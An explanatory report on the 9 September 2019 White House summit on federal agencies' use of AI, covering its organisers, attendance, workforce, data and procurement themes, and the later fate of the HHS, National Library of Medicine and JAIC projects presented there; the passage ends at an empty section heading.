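# The September 2019 White House Summit on Artificial Intelligence in Government

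## What was the summit, and why did the White House hold it?

The White House Summit on Artificial Intelligence in Government, held on Monday 9 September 2019, was about how US federal agencies could use AI in their own work. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), a small office that advises the president on science and technology, hosted the summit. Two of its officials led the day: Kelvin Droegemeier, the director, and Michael Kratsios, the US Chief Technology Officer (US CTO). On its AI web page, *Artificial Intelligence for the American People*, the White House said the purpose was to spark ideas for how the government could adopt AI to do its job and serve the public better.

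Earlier White House meetings on AI had mostly concerned what government could do for companies and researchers. Chris Liddell, the White House deputy chief of staff for policy coordination, drew a distinction that helps to place this one. The federal government pays for AI research, Liddell told the audience, it collects and supplies data, and it regulates or decides not to. It also uses the technology, and according to FedScoop's *White House AI Summit focuses on government as a user*, a trade-press report of the day, that role dominated the meeting. (FedScoop was paraphrasing, so the fourth role may be the reporter's addition to Liddell's list. It fits the rest of the record either way.)

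### What OSTP and the US CTO can do

OSTP's formal powers are mostly limited to bringing people together and giving advice. Congress created the office in 1976 to provide the president with scientific and technical judgment. Its director advises on research budgets and helps agencies coordinate their science and technology work. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2019), the director has no direct authority over agencies or over the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding guidance to them. In April 2019 OSTP had 58 staff, 23 of them on loan from other parts of government.

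The US CTO is a senior technology post within OSTP. It had been vacant since Donald Trump took office, and the Senate confirmed Kratsios on 1 August 2019, as MeriTalk reported in *Kratsios Confirmed as U.S. CTO*. He had held the title for less than six weeks when the summit met, but he had already hosted the White House's 2018 AI summit as a deputy assistant to the president.

The White House's *Executive Order 13859* (2019) shows how OSTP and OMB divide the work. Trump signed it on 11 February 2019 to launch the American AI Initiative, the national AI strategy. He used it to direct OMB to write a memorandum to all agencies on their approach to regulating AI, in coordination with OSTP's director and others. Agencies with regulatory powers would then have 180 days to send OMB their plans for complying. OSTP could not have closed its summit with such an instruction, but it could pass on what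 it heard. At least one summit speaker, federal chief information officer Suzette Kent, came from OMB. She appeared under OMB's name that year in *GTC-DC 2019* (2019), a conference session on AI in citizen services.

### Earlier meetings

The Trump White House held its first AI summit, "Artificial Intelligence for American Industry", on 10 May 2018. In its *Summary of the 2018 White House Summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), OSTP counted over 100 senior officials, academics, heads of industrial research laboratories and business leaders. Purdue University (2018), whose chief scientist attended, reported that 38 companies took part, including Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Ford and United Airlines. Fox Business, in *Tech leaders push for more White House focus on AI*, also mentioned retailers, banks, drugmakers and food companies. The breakout sessions covered research, the workforce, regulatory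 barriers and the uses of AI in particular industries. Kratsios told attendees that the most significant thing government could do for the rest of the country was often to get out of the way.

The government's own use of AI did come up in 2018. "We must bring AI into government as well," Kratsios said in the same speech, and OSTP's summary included a short passage on the subject. Earlier in the administration, the White House had also held the *American Technology Council Summit to Modernize Government Services*, where Trump and senior advisers met 18 chief executives and three university presidents. Working sessions covered cloud computing, ageing systems, procurement, and the recruitment and retraining of federal staff. Liddell spoke at that summit too.

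The American Technology Council meeting was about government technology in general, and the 2018 summit was about industry. Another White House meeting, covered by Fox Business in *Tech execs at White House field ideas for US dominance*, included technology executives, the presidents of leading engineering universities and former Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. The September 2019 summit seems to have been the first White House summit on AI devoted entirely to agencies' own use of it.

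### The gap in the American AI Initiative

Agencies' own use of AI was not one of the pillars of the national strategy either. Kratsios (2019), in *Remarks By Michael Kratsios, U.S. CTO, at Center for Data Innovation Forum*, listed five of them on the morning after the summit:

1. investment in AI research and development;
2. better access to federal data and other AI resources;
3. removal of barriers to AI innovation;
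4. training for American workers;
5. an international environment that favours American AI.

In the same speech, Kratsios mentioned the summit as an example of how AI could transform the country. He did not connect it to any pillar.

The executive order itself is structured slightly differently, with five principles and six objectives, and the government's use of AI is not among them either. A few passages touch on it. Trump wrote that AI would affect the missions of nearly all agencies, included federal workers in the training objective, and asked a committee of senior research officials to lend its expertise to modernising federal technology. But no section required an agency to adopt AI, plan for adopting it or account for the AI it already had.

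Later official descriptions are inconsistent on this point. In January 2020, the White House web page listed the same five pillars, followed by a separate sentence about AI helping the government "work smarter". A month later, OSTP published its first annual report on the strategy, *American Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), which listed six elements. The sixth was "trustworthy AI for government services and missions", and OSTP wrote as though the Initiative had included it from the start, which the text of the order does not support. A later version of the White House's AI page, now in the National Archives, again listed five lines of effort, without government use.

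OSTP staff were nonetheless thinking about government use of AI. The privacy group EPIC (2021) published OSTP slides that it had obtained through a freedom of information request. One slide lists "Leverage AI for government" among the administration's AI priorities, but the next, which summarises the executive order, leaves it out. The White House apparently wanted the government to use AI but had not yet written that into its main AI policy.

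Work was already under way on the other roles on Liddell's list. For research funding, the administration released its first agency-by-agency figures for non-defence AI research, totalling nearly $1 billion, on 10 September, the day after the summit. For data, OMB had asked the public in July which federal datasets and models needed better access or quality for AI research. For regulation, the order had made OMB's memorandum due in August 2019, but Kratsios described the guidance as still in development on 10 September, and the draft came out for comment in January 2020. That memorandum concerned AI in the private sector, so it would not have covered agencies' own systems. The order had started no comparable process for government as a user of AI, and the summit was probably a first attempt to start one. This is an inference from the dates and the texts; OSTP did not describe the summit that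 way.

### The reason OSTP gave

OSTP's own explanation, in the 2020 annual report, was more practical. Companies had already shown that AI could improve services and efficiency, and OSTP thought agencies could learn from them. Some agencies had made a start. The examples OSTP chose were mostly routine work:

- processing grant applications;
- checking solicitations, the documents with which agencies invite bids for contracts, against federal rules;
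- improving nautical charts;
- processing satellite images;
- predicting when equipment would need maintenance.

OSTP saw "significant room for increased use of AI" beyond these. It attributed the slow progress to technical problems, work processes that would have to change, and a shortage of people with the right skills.

At least one of the government's AI projects seems to have moved slowly. In May 2018 OSTP wrote that the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's buying, was testing an AI tool to predict regulatory compliance and would put it into production that year. In February 2020 OSTP described a GSA tool for checking solicitations as a pilot. This is probably the same tool, in which case it remained a pilot through both White House summits. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center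 (JAIC), told the 2019 summit that the United States had an "awful long way to go" with AI.

So OSTP wanted its guests to suggest applications that agencies could adopt soon, based on experience elsewhere, and to advise on managing the resulting changes to staff and procedure. Nothing in this account suggests that OSTP meant the meeting to settle rules for agencies.

### Who came

The public record of the day is limited, and much of it comes from the host. OSTP published a seven-page official summary, the *Summary of the 2019 White House summit on artificial intelligence in government* (2019). It is dated the day of the summit, and a library cataloguer had found it on the White House website by 18 September. Its 2018 counterpart, which suggests what OSTP puts in such documents, contains unattributed takeaways, a list of the administration's achievements and the text of Kratsios's speech.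 This account of the day relies on OSTP's web page, its 2020 annual report and the trade press.

OSTP reported, on the web page and in the annual report, that "over 175 leaders and experts" from government, industry and academia attended. Kratsios said "nearly 200" the day after the summit. Brillient (2019), a government contractor whose president attended, reported about 150 invitations.

OSTP's figure is preferable because it is the most precise and the host was in the best position to count. GovernmentCIO Media's *Federal AI Initiative Focus in White House Summit* gave the same figure within the week, so OSTP did not come up with it months later for the annual report. It is also compatible with Kratsios's figure, since any total from 176 to 199 fits both. Brillient's figure is for invitations and comes from a single guest's company. Nobody outside the White House seems to have made a count,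 so the agreement among the other sources is weaker support than it appears. Nextgov's *White House Touts a Year of AI Initiatives in Roundup Report* (2020), which gives "some 175" experts, was covering OSTP's annual report, and GovernmentCIO Media's wording is close enough to OSTP's to suggest a common origin.

OSTP's web page and annual report don't list the participants, and no full list appears to be public. The press named officials who spoke but not the companies and universities that took part. The only confirmed guest from outside government is Paul Strasser, Brillient's president, who attended as chairman of the Industry Advisory Council, part of a body that brings together government and the technology industry. Brillient wrote that other industry associations were also invited.

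The available accounts identify the large companies that sent people in 2018, but not those that did in 2019. OSTP wrote in its annual report that it had held the summit to draw on the expertise of industry, academia, nonprofits and civil society, but its description of who attended covers only government, industry and academia. None of these accounts mentions a civil liberties group or any other body representing the people whom agencies serve, though some may have attended.

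### The programme

The day combined speeches, group discussions and a closing session on agency projects. Droegemeier, Kratsios, Kent and Liddell all spoke, as did Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter and adviser. FedScoop listed the topics as American leadership in AI, government-wide AI initiatives and the retraining of workers, but did not say who spoke about which. Ivanka Trump may well have covered retraining, and Kent the government-wide initiatives. The order of the opening speeches is unknown.

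Kratsios, the US CTO, linked the summit to the national strategy. GovernmentCIO Media quoted him as saying that the administration was "completely committed" to developing its AI capabilities under that strategy. He said AI could cut costs and improve public services, and he promised that new AI technologies would be developed in ways that promoted public trust and protected civil liberties.

Brillient confirmed that participants split into breakout groups. OSTP named three subjects for the summit as a whole: best practices in using AI, partnerships, and ways to build a federal AI workforce. The breakout groups may have discussed these subjects, although OSTP did not say so on its web page.

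The agency session came last, and FedScoop's reporter thought it was the best part of the day. Lynne Parker, OSTP's assistant director for artificial intelligence, led the panel, according to an OSTP photo caption. Shanahan spoke first, for the JAIC. Patricia Flatley Brennan, who headed the National Library of Medicine at the National Institutes of Health, then described the library's work on searching medical literature. Charles Keckler of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) spoke last and described a pilot that used AI to look for outdated regulations.

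## What was said about workforce, data and procurement?

OSTP listed workforce among the summit's subjects, along with best practices in the use of AI and partnerships with outside bodies, but did not mention data or procurement. The list appears in almost the same words on the White House web page and in OSTP's annual report, so the two amount to one source. Data and procurement may still have come up, because OSTP described partnerships elsewhere in the report as a way to share facilities, datasets and expertise, and a conversation about that could easily have reached an agency's records or contracts. The press did not report what the breakout groups said. Several officials who took part spoke about workforce, data and procurement problems at other events in 2019, and those remarks are a better guide to the administration's thinking than the news coverage of the summit.

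### Workforce

Agencies were short of people who could build AI systems or evaluate commercial ones. They also employed many people whose work AI might change or take over. The speeches covered "reskilling", or retraining existing staff for different work, among other topics, so at least one speaker probably addressed how AI would affect jobs. Neither FedScoop nor GovernmentCIO Media quoted anything from that part of the day.

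Lynne Parker, who led the summit's panel on agency projects, had said in April that the government had no overall strategy for preparing its workers for AI, according to Federal Times' *Agencies are stepping up to prepare the workforce for AI* (2019). Agencies were instead offering their own short courses in IT, cybersecurity and AI. Parker thought this was right, because each agency knows best what skills its work requires. That seems right for a large agency with its own specialists, but it's less clear how an agency with no AI staff would design an AI course. Parker expected most people's jobs to change and a small percentage to disappear.

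Kent, the federal chief information officer, made a similar argument at a Bipartisan Policy Center event in October, which MeriTalk covered. Kent said that some roles would disappear, but that few people enjoyed copying data from one report into another, and that there were more openings in data and computing than people to fill them. This is a reasonable reply to the fear that AI will leave fewer jobs overall, but a data-entry clerk would need a lot of retraining to fill one of those openings. Kent had overseen one retraining programme for federal staff, the Federal Cyber Reskilling Academy, but it taught cybersecurity. At another event, ExecutiveGov reported, Kent said that retraining had to reach "a broader swath of employees".

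Executive Order 13859 offered these employees little. As MeriTalk pointed out, it did not address the jobs that AI might make obsolete. In the order, Trump directed agencies to prioritise AI in their fellowship and service programmes, but most of the programmes OSTP listed a year later fund students and early-career researchers. Those programmes add to the national supply of AI researchers, some of whom may end up in government. The National Institutes of Health came closer to addressing the agencies' own problem by offering internships that brought in AI experts to work beside its staff.

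In the same annual report, from February 2020, OSTP wrote that agencies were "exploring appropriate approaches" to hiring, training, reskilling and retaining federal workers with the skills to apply AI. This suggests agencies had settled little in the ten months since Parker's remarks. The passage does not mention staff who might lose their jobs. OSTP also expected partnerships with companies and universities to speed up the work, so the summit's discussions of partnerships and workforce probably overlapped.

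### Data

When the administration discussed federal data in 2019, it mostly talked about giving it to people outside government. At the summit, Liddell listed supplying data as one of the government's roles. The next morning, Kratsios spoke of improving "public access to high quality federal data" for AI research and testing. OMB's July request for comments on federal datasets and models was also meant to support research.

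OSTP described several obstacles to using government data. Some data was in the wrong format, of poor quality or unsuitable in scale. Researchers had trouble finding datasets, getting access to them and using them. Agencies also had to consider where the data came from, who was allowed to see it, and whether releasing it would compromise privacy, security or intellectual property. For example, the National Science Foundation and the Federal Highway Administration were working on privacy techniques that would let researchers use a highway research dataset remotely.

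An agency that wants AI for its own work has some of the same problems. It may not need to release any data, so the privacy question is whether it may use data it already holds for a new purpose. Format and quality probably matter more, because the system has to process whatever arrives each day rather than one dataset cleaned for publication. For example, GSA's tool for checking contract solicitations could not read scanned PDF files, according to Washington Technology's *GSA taps AI to review contract solicitations* (2018). It therefore could not check any solicitation that an agency had posted as a scan, and publishing more datasets for researchers would not have fixed that.

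The main policy that covered both kinds of use was the Federal Data Strategy, a set of principles and practices for managing agency data that OMB established in 2019. It grew out of a goal in the March 2018 President's Management Agenda to treat data as a strategic asset, and OSTP said the strategy aimed to serve both "agency missions and the public good". An action plan for 2020 gave agencies specific steps, with deadlines and responsible bodies. On its AI page, however, the White House described the strategy under the heading of data for AI research, where it also mentioned the OPEN Government Data Act, a law on making government data public.

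Kent seems to have been more concerned with the agencies' side of the problem. At a technology conference earlier in 2019, Kent named three foundations for AI in government (data, policy and the agencies' shared capabilities) and said data was the toughest in terms of investment, according to GovCIO Media's *Leaders Tackle the Current Federal State of AI*. Kent also spoke at the summit and may have repeated the point there, but the press reports don't quote Kent on data or discuss how an agency should prepare its records for its own AI systems.

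### Procurement

A buyer of ordinary software can write down what the program has to do and check each function before paying. This works less well for AI, because an AI system gives the right answer only some of the time, and how often depends on whether the buyer's data resembles the data the system learned from. The buyer has to test the system on the agency's own cases, decide how many mistakes are acceptable and keep checking after the purchase. That takes technical knowledge that a contracting office may not have. The GovLab's *A Snapshot of Artificial Intelligence Procurement Challenges* (2023) lists technical familiarity, relations with vendors, data governance and the risk of over-promising among the difficulties.

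The record of the summit contains nothing on contract rules, although procurement had been on the programme of the earlier American Technology Council meeting. It does show a wish to learn from companies, since OSTP described the summit in the annual report under a heading about private-sector expertise. In its chapter on research, OSTP also wrote that one of the government's roles was to "procure and adapt commercial AI capabilities for government missions". The administration clearly expected agencies to buy AI, but it had said much less about how they should do it.

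Digital Liberty, a free-market advocacy group, wanted the government to rely on companies. In the group's comment on the summit, *AI Front & Center at White House*, Henry Rademacher argued that the private sector manages costs better. His example was a $2 billion website, presumably HealthCare.gov, that the Obama administration had commissioned and that did not work. Private contractors built most of HealthCare.gov, so it is better evidence that the government was bad at buying technology than that it should buy more of it.

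GSA's AI for Citizen Services programme brought public managers together with American businesses to evaluate automation products, and Parker told the April event that the administration might expand it. In September 2019 GSA also launched an AI Center of Excellence, a team that helps agencies find uses for AI and choose suitable methods. OMB policy later covered contracting for AI, and OMB was revising its policies by April 2025, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025).

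#### GSA's solicitation tool

GSA's best-known AI project in this area, the Solicitation Review Tool, used AI in procurement rather than buying it. GSA built the tool itself to check whether agencies' solicitations complied with Section 508, the federal rule that digital products and services must be accessible to people with disabilities. In its annual report, OSTP described an unnamed pilot in nearly the same words Washington Technology had used for this tool, so the two are almost certainly the same. None of the reports of the summit mentions the tool.

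GSA staff had manually reviewed about 1% of the solicitations from a ten-year period and found that only 10% of those contained adequate accessibility language, according to Nextgov's *GSA Testing Tool to Ensure Tech Projects Meet Accessibility Rules* (2019). Agencies were posting at least 500 new solicitations a day on FedBizOpps, then the government's main contracting website. "We could hire 1,000 people, but it wasn't going to work," said Marina Fox, who led the project, in Federal News Network's *How GSA uses AI to keep agencies on the right side*. Agencies also faced pressure from lawsuits over inaccessible government websites.

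The tool worked in steps:

1. It scanned the solicitations on FedBizOpps.
2. It picked out the ones for information technology.
3. A predictive model, which GSA had started on a set of 1,000 solicitations, estimated whether each text met Section 508.
4. If the text fell short, the agency had to file an amendment.

Fox put the tool's accuracy at 95%. How good that is depends on the mix of documents GSA tested, which Fox did not give in Washington Technology's report. If only one solicitation in ten complied, a program that called every solicitation non-compliant would be right 90% of the time. A contracting officer considering a vendor's "95% accurate" product would need to ask about this mix, and many probably wouldn't know to.

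The tool was also late. GSA had first hoped to put it into production in spring 2018. In October 2018 Fox gave a target of autumn 2019, and in April 2019 Nextgov reported that agencies would have it by September, the month of the summit. It was still a pilot in February 2020 but later went into regular use. According to GSA's *Solicitation Review Tool (SRT)*, a page last updated in March 2022, it scanned new solicitations every 24 hours and sent doubtful ones to agency staff for manual review. A newer version, described in GSA's *Introducing the New and Improved Solicitation Review Tool*, can also check a draft before publication and write the missing accessibility language.

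OSTP had described the pilot as a tool for evaluating "regulatory compliance in contracting programs", but it checked for only one regulation. Fox had suggested in 2018 that it could also cover cybersecurity and environmental rules. In 2022 GSA still described cybersecurity checks as something for the future, and it later listed support for "broader solicitation requirements" as upcoming work.

### Public trust, risks and critics

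At the summit, Kratsios ended the promise about public trust and civil liberties by saying that AI development would remain "consistent with our common principles", GovernmentCIO Media reported. Kratsios used nearly the same words the next morning, straight after praising the AI principles that the United States and other democracies had agreed that May at the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. The "common principles" were probably the OECD's, which include fairness, transparency, robustness and accountability and could apply to agencies as readily as to companies. In the summit remarks quoted in the press, Kratsios did not explain how an agency would meet them.

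Kratsios's speech the next morning did not fill the gap either. He spoke of authoritarian governments that use AI to watch their people and limit speech, and of OMB's coming guidance on private-sector AI. Neither would cover an American agency that wrongly refused someone a benefit because its own system made a mistake.

Neither OSTP nor the press listed risk among the day's topics. In the case studies, officials described their own departments' projects. The groups may have discussed safeguards under the broad heading of "best practices", but no account mentions a session on privacy, bias or errors, or a speaker invited to argue against a use of AI.

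OSTP gave trust more space in the annual report and used the word in two senses. In describing what the government was learning from companies, it wrote of "organizational trust", meaning agencies' own willingness to adopt AI. Elsewhere it wrote that federal AI had to build "citizen trust" and respect privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and it promised an approach to governing the government's own use of AI. An agency can build organizational trust without earning citizen trust, for instance if its staff come to rely on a system that the public has good reason to distrust.

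Published criticism of the summit is scarce. Digital Liberty, which supported the event, came closest to criticizing it. Rademacher wrote that people had valid concerns about privacy, about technology companies using AI unethically and about losing their jobs to machines. Rademacher asked for a transparent process that did not benefit only the largest corporations. At the October event with Kent, the Republican congressman Will Hurd doubted whether the government and the public could keep up with the technology, but he also wanted the government to adopt AI faster and to remove "onerous regulations".

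The administration does not seem to have replied to Digital Liberty directly. Its closest answer on jobs was Kent's remark in October that "creating fear about that is not the best path forward". On privacy and civil liberties, the only answer in the reports of the summit is Kratsios's general assurance.

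## Which AI projects did agencies present, and what became of them?

Of the projects officials presented on the closing panel, only the National Library of Medicine's new way of ranking search results has a clear record of lasting use. The HHS project led to modest corrections and a much more ambitious rule that never took effect.

### HHS and outdated regulations

Charles Keckler, HHS's associate deputy secretary, called the project "AI for deregulation". It was about a year old and used natural language processing, software that analyses ordinary text, to look for HHS regulations that might be obsolete, ineffective or too burdensome. Experts would review the results, and HHS would then change or repeal rules where warranted.

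Keckler told the audience that 85% of HHS regulations from before 1990 had never been edited. Some were certainly obsolete, but it was hard to know which. Keckler said the word "telegram" in a rule was "a good clue".

HHS's *Securing Updated and Necessary Statutory Evaluations Timely* (2020), a proposed rule, attributes the 85% figure to an analysis dated March 2019, six months before the summit. The same analysis found nearly 300 citations to sections that no longer existed, more than 50 requirements to submit paper documents in triplicate or quadruplicate, and 114 parts of the rulebook with no regulatory body listed.

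HHS's *Regulatory Clean Up Initiative* (2020) gives an outline of the method:

1. The tool analysed the text of HHS's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of federal rules in force.
2. It highlighted "candidate" provisions that could be out of date.
3. HHS's own experts checked the candidates.
4. HHS published amendments for some of those the experts confirmed.

Some of this work needed little AI. A program can find a dead citation by comparing it with a list of current sections, and a word search can find "telegram". Burdensome rules are much harder to detect, because a rule's text doesn't show what it costs to obey or what harm it prevents. HHS seems to have recognised this. In November 2020 it described detecting "ineffective" and "excessively burdensome" rules as something for future versions, although Keckler had included both among the pilot's aims.

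#### Why an unedited rule may not be obsolete

A signal that picks out 85% of the older rules hardly narrows the search. It also measures the wrong thing, since an agency can review a rule, decide that it works and leave the text alone. HHS made this argument under the next administration, in *Withdrawing Rule on Securing Updated and Necessary Statutory Evaluations Timely* (2022). The law on reviewing old rules expressly allows an agency to continue them "without change". HHS also cited long-standing rules that companies rely on, such as those on food labelling and colour additives.

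One commenter disagreed, arguing that a rule from the 1980s or 1990s is probably out of date because its drafters could not have foreseen later technology. HHS replied that the commenter had offered no support for this. Two commenters said HHS had likewise not supported its own claim that old rules had survived because they worked. They had a point. HHS had offered examples and supportive comments from industry but no count of how many unedited rules were still sound, and neither side could say what share of the 85% needed changing.

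Recently edited rules can also contain errors. In 2009 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the HHS agency that runs these two public health insurance programmes, revised a Medicaid rule and mistyped a reference that had been correct the year before, and the error was still there in 2020. A rule that mentions telegrams may need only one word replaced.

#### The 2020 clean-up

HHS published its corrections in a rule on 16 November 2020. The rule fixed nearly 100 citations, along with misspellings and other errors, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Tool Will Examine Health Rules for Errors, Inconsistencies* (2020). One correction removed a reference to a standard for lowfat cottage cheese that the Food and Drug Administration had revoked in 1996. Others replaced references to the Community Services Administration's poverty guidelines with ones to the guidelines HHS now issues.

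HHS described all of this as "non-substantive", so the first rule to come out of "AI for deregulation" did not deregulate anything, but it was still useful. HHS explained that small fixes pile up because they are often not worth a separate rulemaking, and that it could now make many at once. A month later, HHS's *Regulatory Clean Up Initiative; Correction* (2020) fixed a wrong section number in the clean-up rule's explanation.

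In 2022 HHS wrote that the clean-up had successfully dealt with the broken links the AI review found. But the review found nearly 300 and the clean-up corrected nearly 100, which is hard to reconcile with HHS's statement unless HHS counted the links differently or fixed the rest elsewhere.

#### From flagging rules to letting them expire

HHS also used the pilot's findings to argue for the SUNSET rule, which it proposed on 4 November 2020. Under the proposal, most HHS regulations would expire automatically unless the department assessed them on time, and then again every ten years. HHS argued that staff had treated this kind of maintenance as "rainy day activities" and would keep doing so without a strong incentive. The final version came out on 19 January 2021, the day before Joe Biden took office, and gave HHS five years to assess most existing rules instead of the proposed two.

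Under the SUNSET rule, a good regulation could lapse because nobody had reviewed it in time, whereas in the pilot a flagged rule stayed in force until an expert found something wrong with it.

Almost all of the more than 500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Santa Clara County and other plaintiffs sued in March 2021, and HHS postponed the rule before it took effect. HHS withdrew it in May 2022, calling the expiry provision "unsound and in our view unlawful". One reason was that the evidence did not fit the law well. The Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 requires agencies to review rules that significantly affect many small businesses and other small entities. HHS estimated that about 530 of its 3,574 rulemakings did, and it had conceded in the SUNSET rule that AI could not easily identify them. Commenters had also complained that HHS never published the method behind the AI review, and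 HHS had confirmed that it did not tell the public about the project.

#### GSA's regulatory-review contract

According to the White House's archived AI page, the HHS pilot "led to a new effort announced by GSA" to help agencies use AI in reviewing regulations and writing new ones. This is the White House's clearest statement that anything shown at the summit led to further work.

The effort was almost certainly the contract that GSA (2020) announced that September, since the two descriptions share much of their wording. The contract was worth $9.9 million over several years and went to Deloitte Consulting and Esper, a software company. GSA's announcement did not mention HHS, so the White House is the only source for the claim that the effort grew out of HHS's work. GSA also did not set a target for the software or name any agency that would use it, so it is difficult to judge what the government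 got for its money.

#### AI and regulations in 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration took up the idea on a much larger scale. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team then associated with Elon Musk, used an AI tool to list rules to delete. Thubron, drawing on the Washington Post, reported in *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* that the team planned to analyse around 200,000 federal regulations and eliminate half of them by the first anniversary of Trump's inauguration.

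The tool was probably SweetREX, named after its creator, Christopher Sweet, an undergraduate on the DOGE team. According to Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA*, a legal commentary, DOGE used SweetREX to review more than a thousand sections of rules at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) and reportedly to write all of the deregulations at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Its instructions covered rules that imposed costs on private companies, limited business innovation or used race-based classifications, according to Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026). It could process more than 100,000 public comments in under half an hour.

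FedScoop reported that documents released to the campaign group Democracy Forward show that a presentation at HUD treated eliminating a rule as "the default case". That approach is closer to the SUNSET rule than to the pilot Keckler described, because a rule's defenders must argue for keeping it.

The Transportation Department went further and planned to have AI draft new rules. In December 2025 it demonstrated the idea to more than 100 employees, and the presenter said Google's Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing, according to ProPublica's *Transportation Department Plans to Use AI to Write Regulations* (2026). The department's general counsel thought a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. By January 2026 the department had used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule, according to Engadget's *Trump admin reportedly plans to use AI to write federal regulations*.

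Critics object that officials are handing over work that requires legal judgement. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) described the Transportation Department's plan as outsourcing work that legal and policy experts usually do. The objection in Notice & Comment concerns reasoned decision-making. An agency that repeals a rule has to explain why, and a court can strike down the repeal if the explanation is inadequate. A tool can produce an explanation in seconds even if no one at the agency has weighed the reasons. Thubron has already reported that DOGE's tool misread the law.

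The White House said in 2025 that the work was at an early stage. "No single plan has been approved or green-lit," said its spokesperson Harrison Fields, in an article preserved in News Sniffer's *Doge reportedly using AI tool to create 'delete list' of federal regulations*. This does not really address the reported use at HUD and the consumer bureau. Compliance Today (2026), a magazine for health-care compliance staff, offers a better defence. Offices at CMS have wish lists of changes they never reach, and budgets and staff are shrinking. An official could paste a whole part of the Medicare rules into an AI tool and ask it to find redundant definitions, outdated references and inconsistent terms. This proposal looks a lot like the HHS pilot, and the risk is low as long as someone checks the results.

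There seems to be no documented link between the HHS pilot and either SweetREX or the Transportation Department's plan. Their shared purpose is weak evidence that the other two came from the pilot, because every administration since Jimmy Carter's has told agencies to review old rules, and by 2025 anyone with a chatbot could have thought of using AI to do it.

### The National Library of Medicine and PubMed

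Brennan, the library's director, presented a better way to order search results in PubMed, the library's free database of medical and biological literature. PubMed held over 30 million citations in 2019 and traditionally listed the newest articles first, so a doctor searching for a common disease could get pages of recent but marginal papers before reaching a useful one.

Nicolas Fiorini and colleagues at the library described the new ranking, called Best Match, in the journal PLOS Biology in 2018. It works in two stages. First, a standard formula called BM25 scores each article that matches the search. An article scores higher if the search words appear in it often, and rare words count for more than common ones. The formula also adjusts for length, so that long entries don't score higher merely because they contain more words.

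A machine-learning model then reorders the 500 highest-scoring articles. The developers trained this model, a type called LambdaMART, on records of past searches, treating articles that users clicked on as more relevant. It uses dozens of signals. The most important include how often people have used an article, its publication date, its type and its score from the first stage. Running the slower model on only 500 articles keeps the search fast.

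In a test with real users, Best Match raised the click-through rate, the share of searches in which someone clicks on a result, by over 20%. This is good evidence that people preferred the new order, but weaker evidence that they found better medical research, because the developers had trained the model on clicks. Ranking papers partly by past use may also help already popular papers stay near the top.

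Brennan said the algorithm had been in testing for two years and would go live "within the next two months". But PubMed users had been able to choose Best Match since June 2017, so Brennan probably meant that it would become the default. The library released a redesigned PubMed with Best Match as the default order in November 2019, close to Brennan's forecast, and the new site replaced the old one in May 2020. Best Match was still the default in 2025.

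#### Automated indexing

GovernmentCIO Media reported on a different project from the same presentation, the automated indexing of medical citations. Indexing means labelling each article with subject terms from a fixed vocabulary, so that a search for "heart attack" also finds papers that only use the phrase "myocardial infarction". Unlike ranking, which only orders the results, indexing affects which articles a search finds, so a badly indexed paper may be missing from the results.

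In 2019 software suggested terms and human indexers made most of the decisions. The library moved to automated indexing in April 2022, with people reviewing a selection of the results, and in 2024 it replaced the older algorithm with a neural network. Indexing an article used to take weeks or months and now usually takes about a day. But in 2025 Alexandre Amar-Zifkin and other medical librarians reported that the earlier automated system often missed important concepts. Those omissions matter most for systematic reviews, where researchers try to find every relevant study.

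### The Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

Shanahan gave a broad account of the JAIC's first year. The examples reported in the press were about disaster relief: tracking wildfires, analysing flood and road conditions, and assessing damage to infrastructure. The systems looked for patterns in overhead images. In the wildfire project, for instance, software searched aerial video for the edge of a fire and mapped it, so that crews would not have to wait for someone to draw the line by hand.

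Disaster relief was a sensible place for the JAIC to start because the images were available, mistakes were easier to correct than in combat, and the goal of finding fires faster was uncontroversial. But in 2020 the centre made warfighting its priority, and that May GSA, acting on the JAIC's behalf, awarded Booz Allen Hamilton a contract worth up to $800 million for that work. It is unclear how long emergency crews kept using the wildfire and flood tools.

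Shanahan also told the summit that "2020 is the year of AI for the Department of Defense". That was about right if he meant that AI would get money and attention. The department adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and in July it announced further work with GSA's technology teams on using data to speed up adoption, as Sybert (2020) reported in *GSA Centers of Excellence, JAIC Leverage Data to Accelerate DoD AI Adoption*.

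It looks too optimistic as a forecast about working systems. In February 2022, congressional auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that most of the department's AI for warfighting was still in development. One likely reason is that the JAIC was supposed to spread AI across the department but lacked the authority to make the military services cooperate, a problem that researchers at RAND, a policy institute, had identified in December 2019.

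In December 2021 the department announced a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which absorbed the JAIC along with the department's data office and team of software specialists. The new office was fully running by June 2022. It reported directly to the department's leadership, which partly addressed RAND's criticism. In August 2025 the department moved it lower in the hierarchy, under the official in charge of research and engineering.

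### Which projects lasted, and who measured them

Best Match is the clearest success. The library adopted it, tested it on real searches and kept it. Automated indexing has also lasted, although the evidence on its quality is more mixed. The HHS pilot produced one published set of corrections, and its most ambitious use ended when HHS withdrew the SUNSET rule. The JAIC's staff and mission continued in a larger office, but there is little public evidence on how well its disaster tools worked.

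The library could measure its tool's performance more easily than HHS could, because millions of people search PubMed and every click gives some information about the ranking. HHS had no such data, but it could have published the share of flagged provisions that its experts agreed were out of date. Other agencies would have learned far more about the tool from that number than from the 85% figure, and GSA's contract would have been the natural place to use it.

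Agencies still have trouble learning from one another's AI projects. In a more recent review, GAO found that the Defense Department, GSA and two other departments were not systematically collecting lessons from the AI they bought. Officials said their agencies' policies did not require it.

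## How far did the summit shape later rules on government use of AI?

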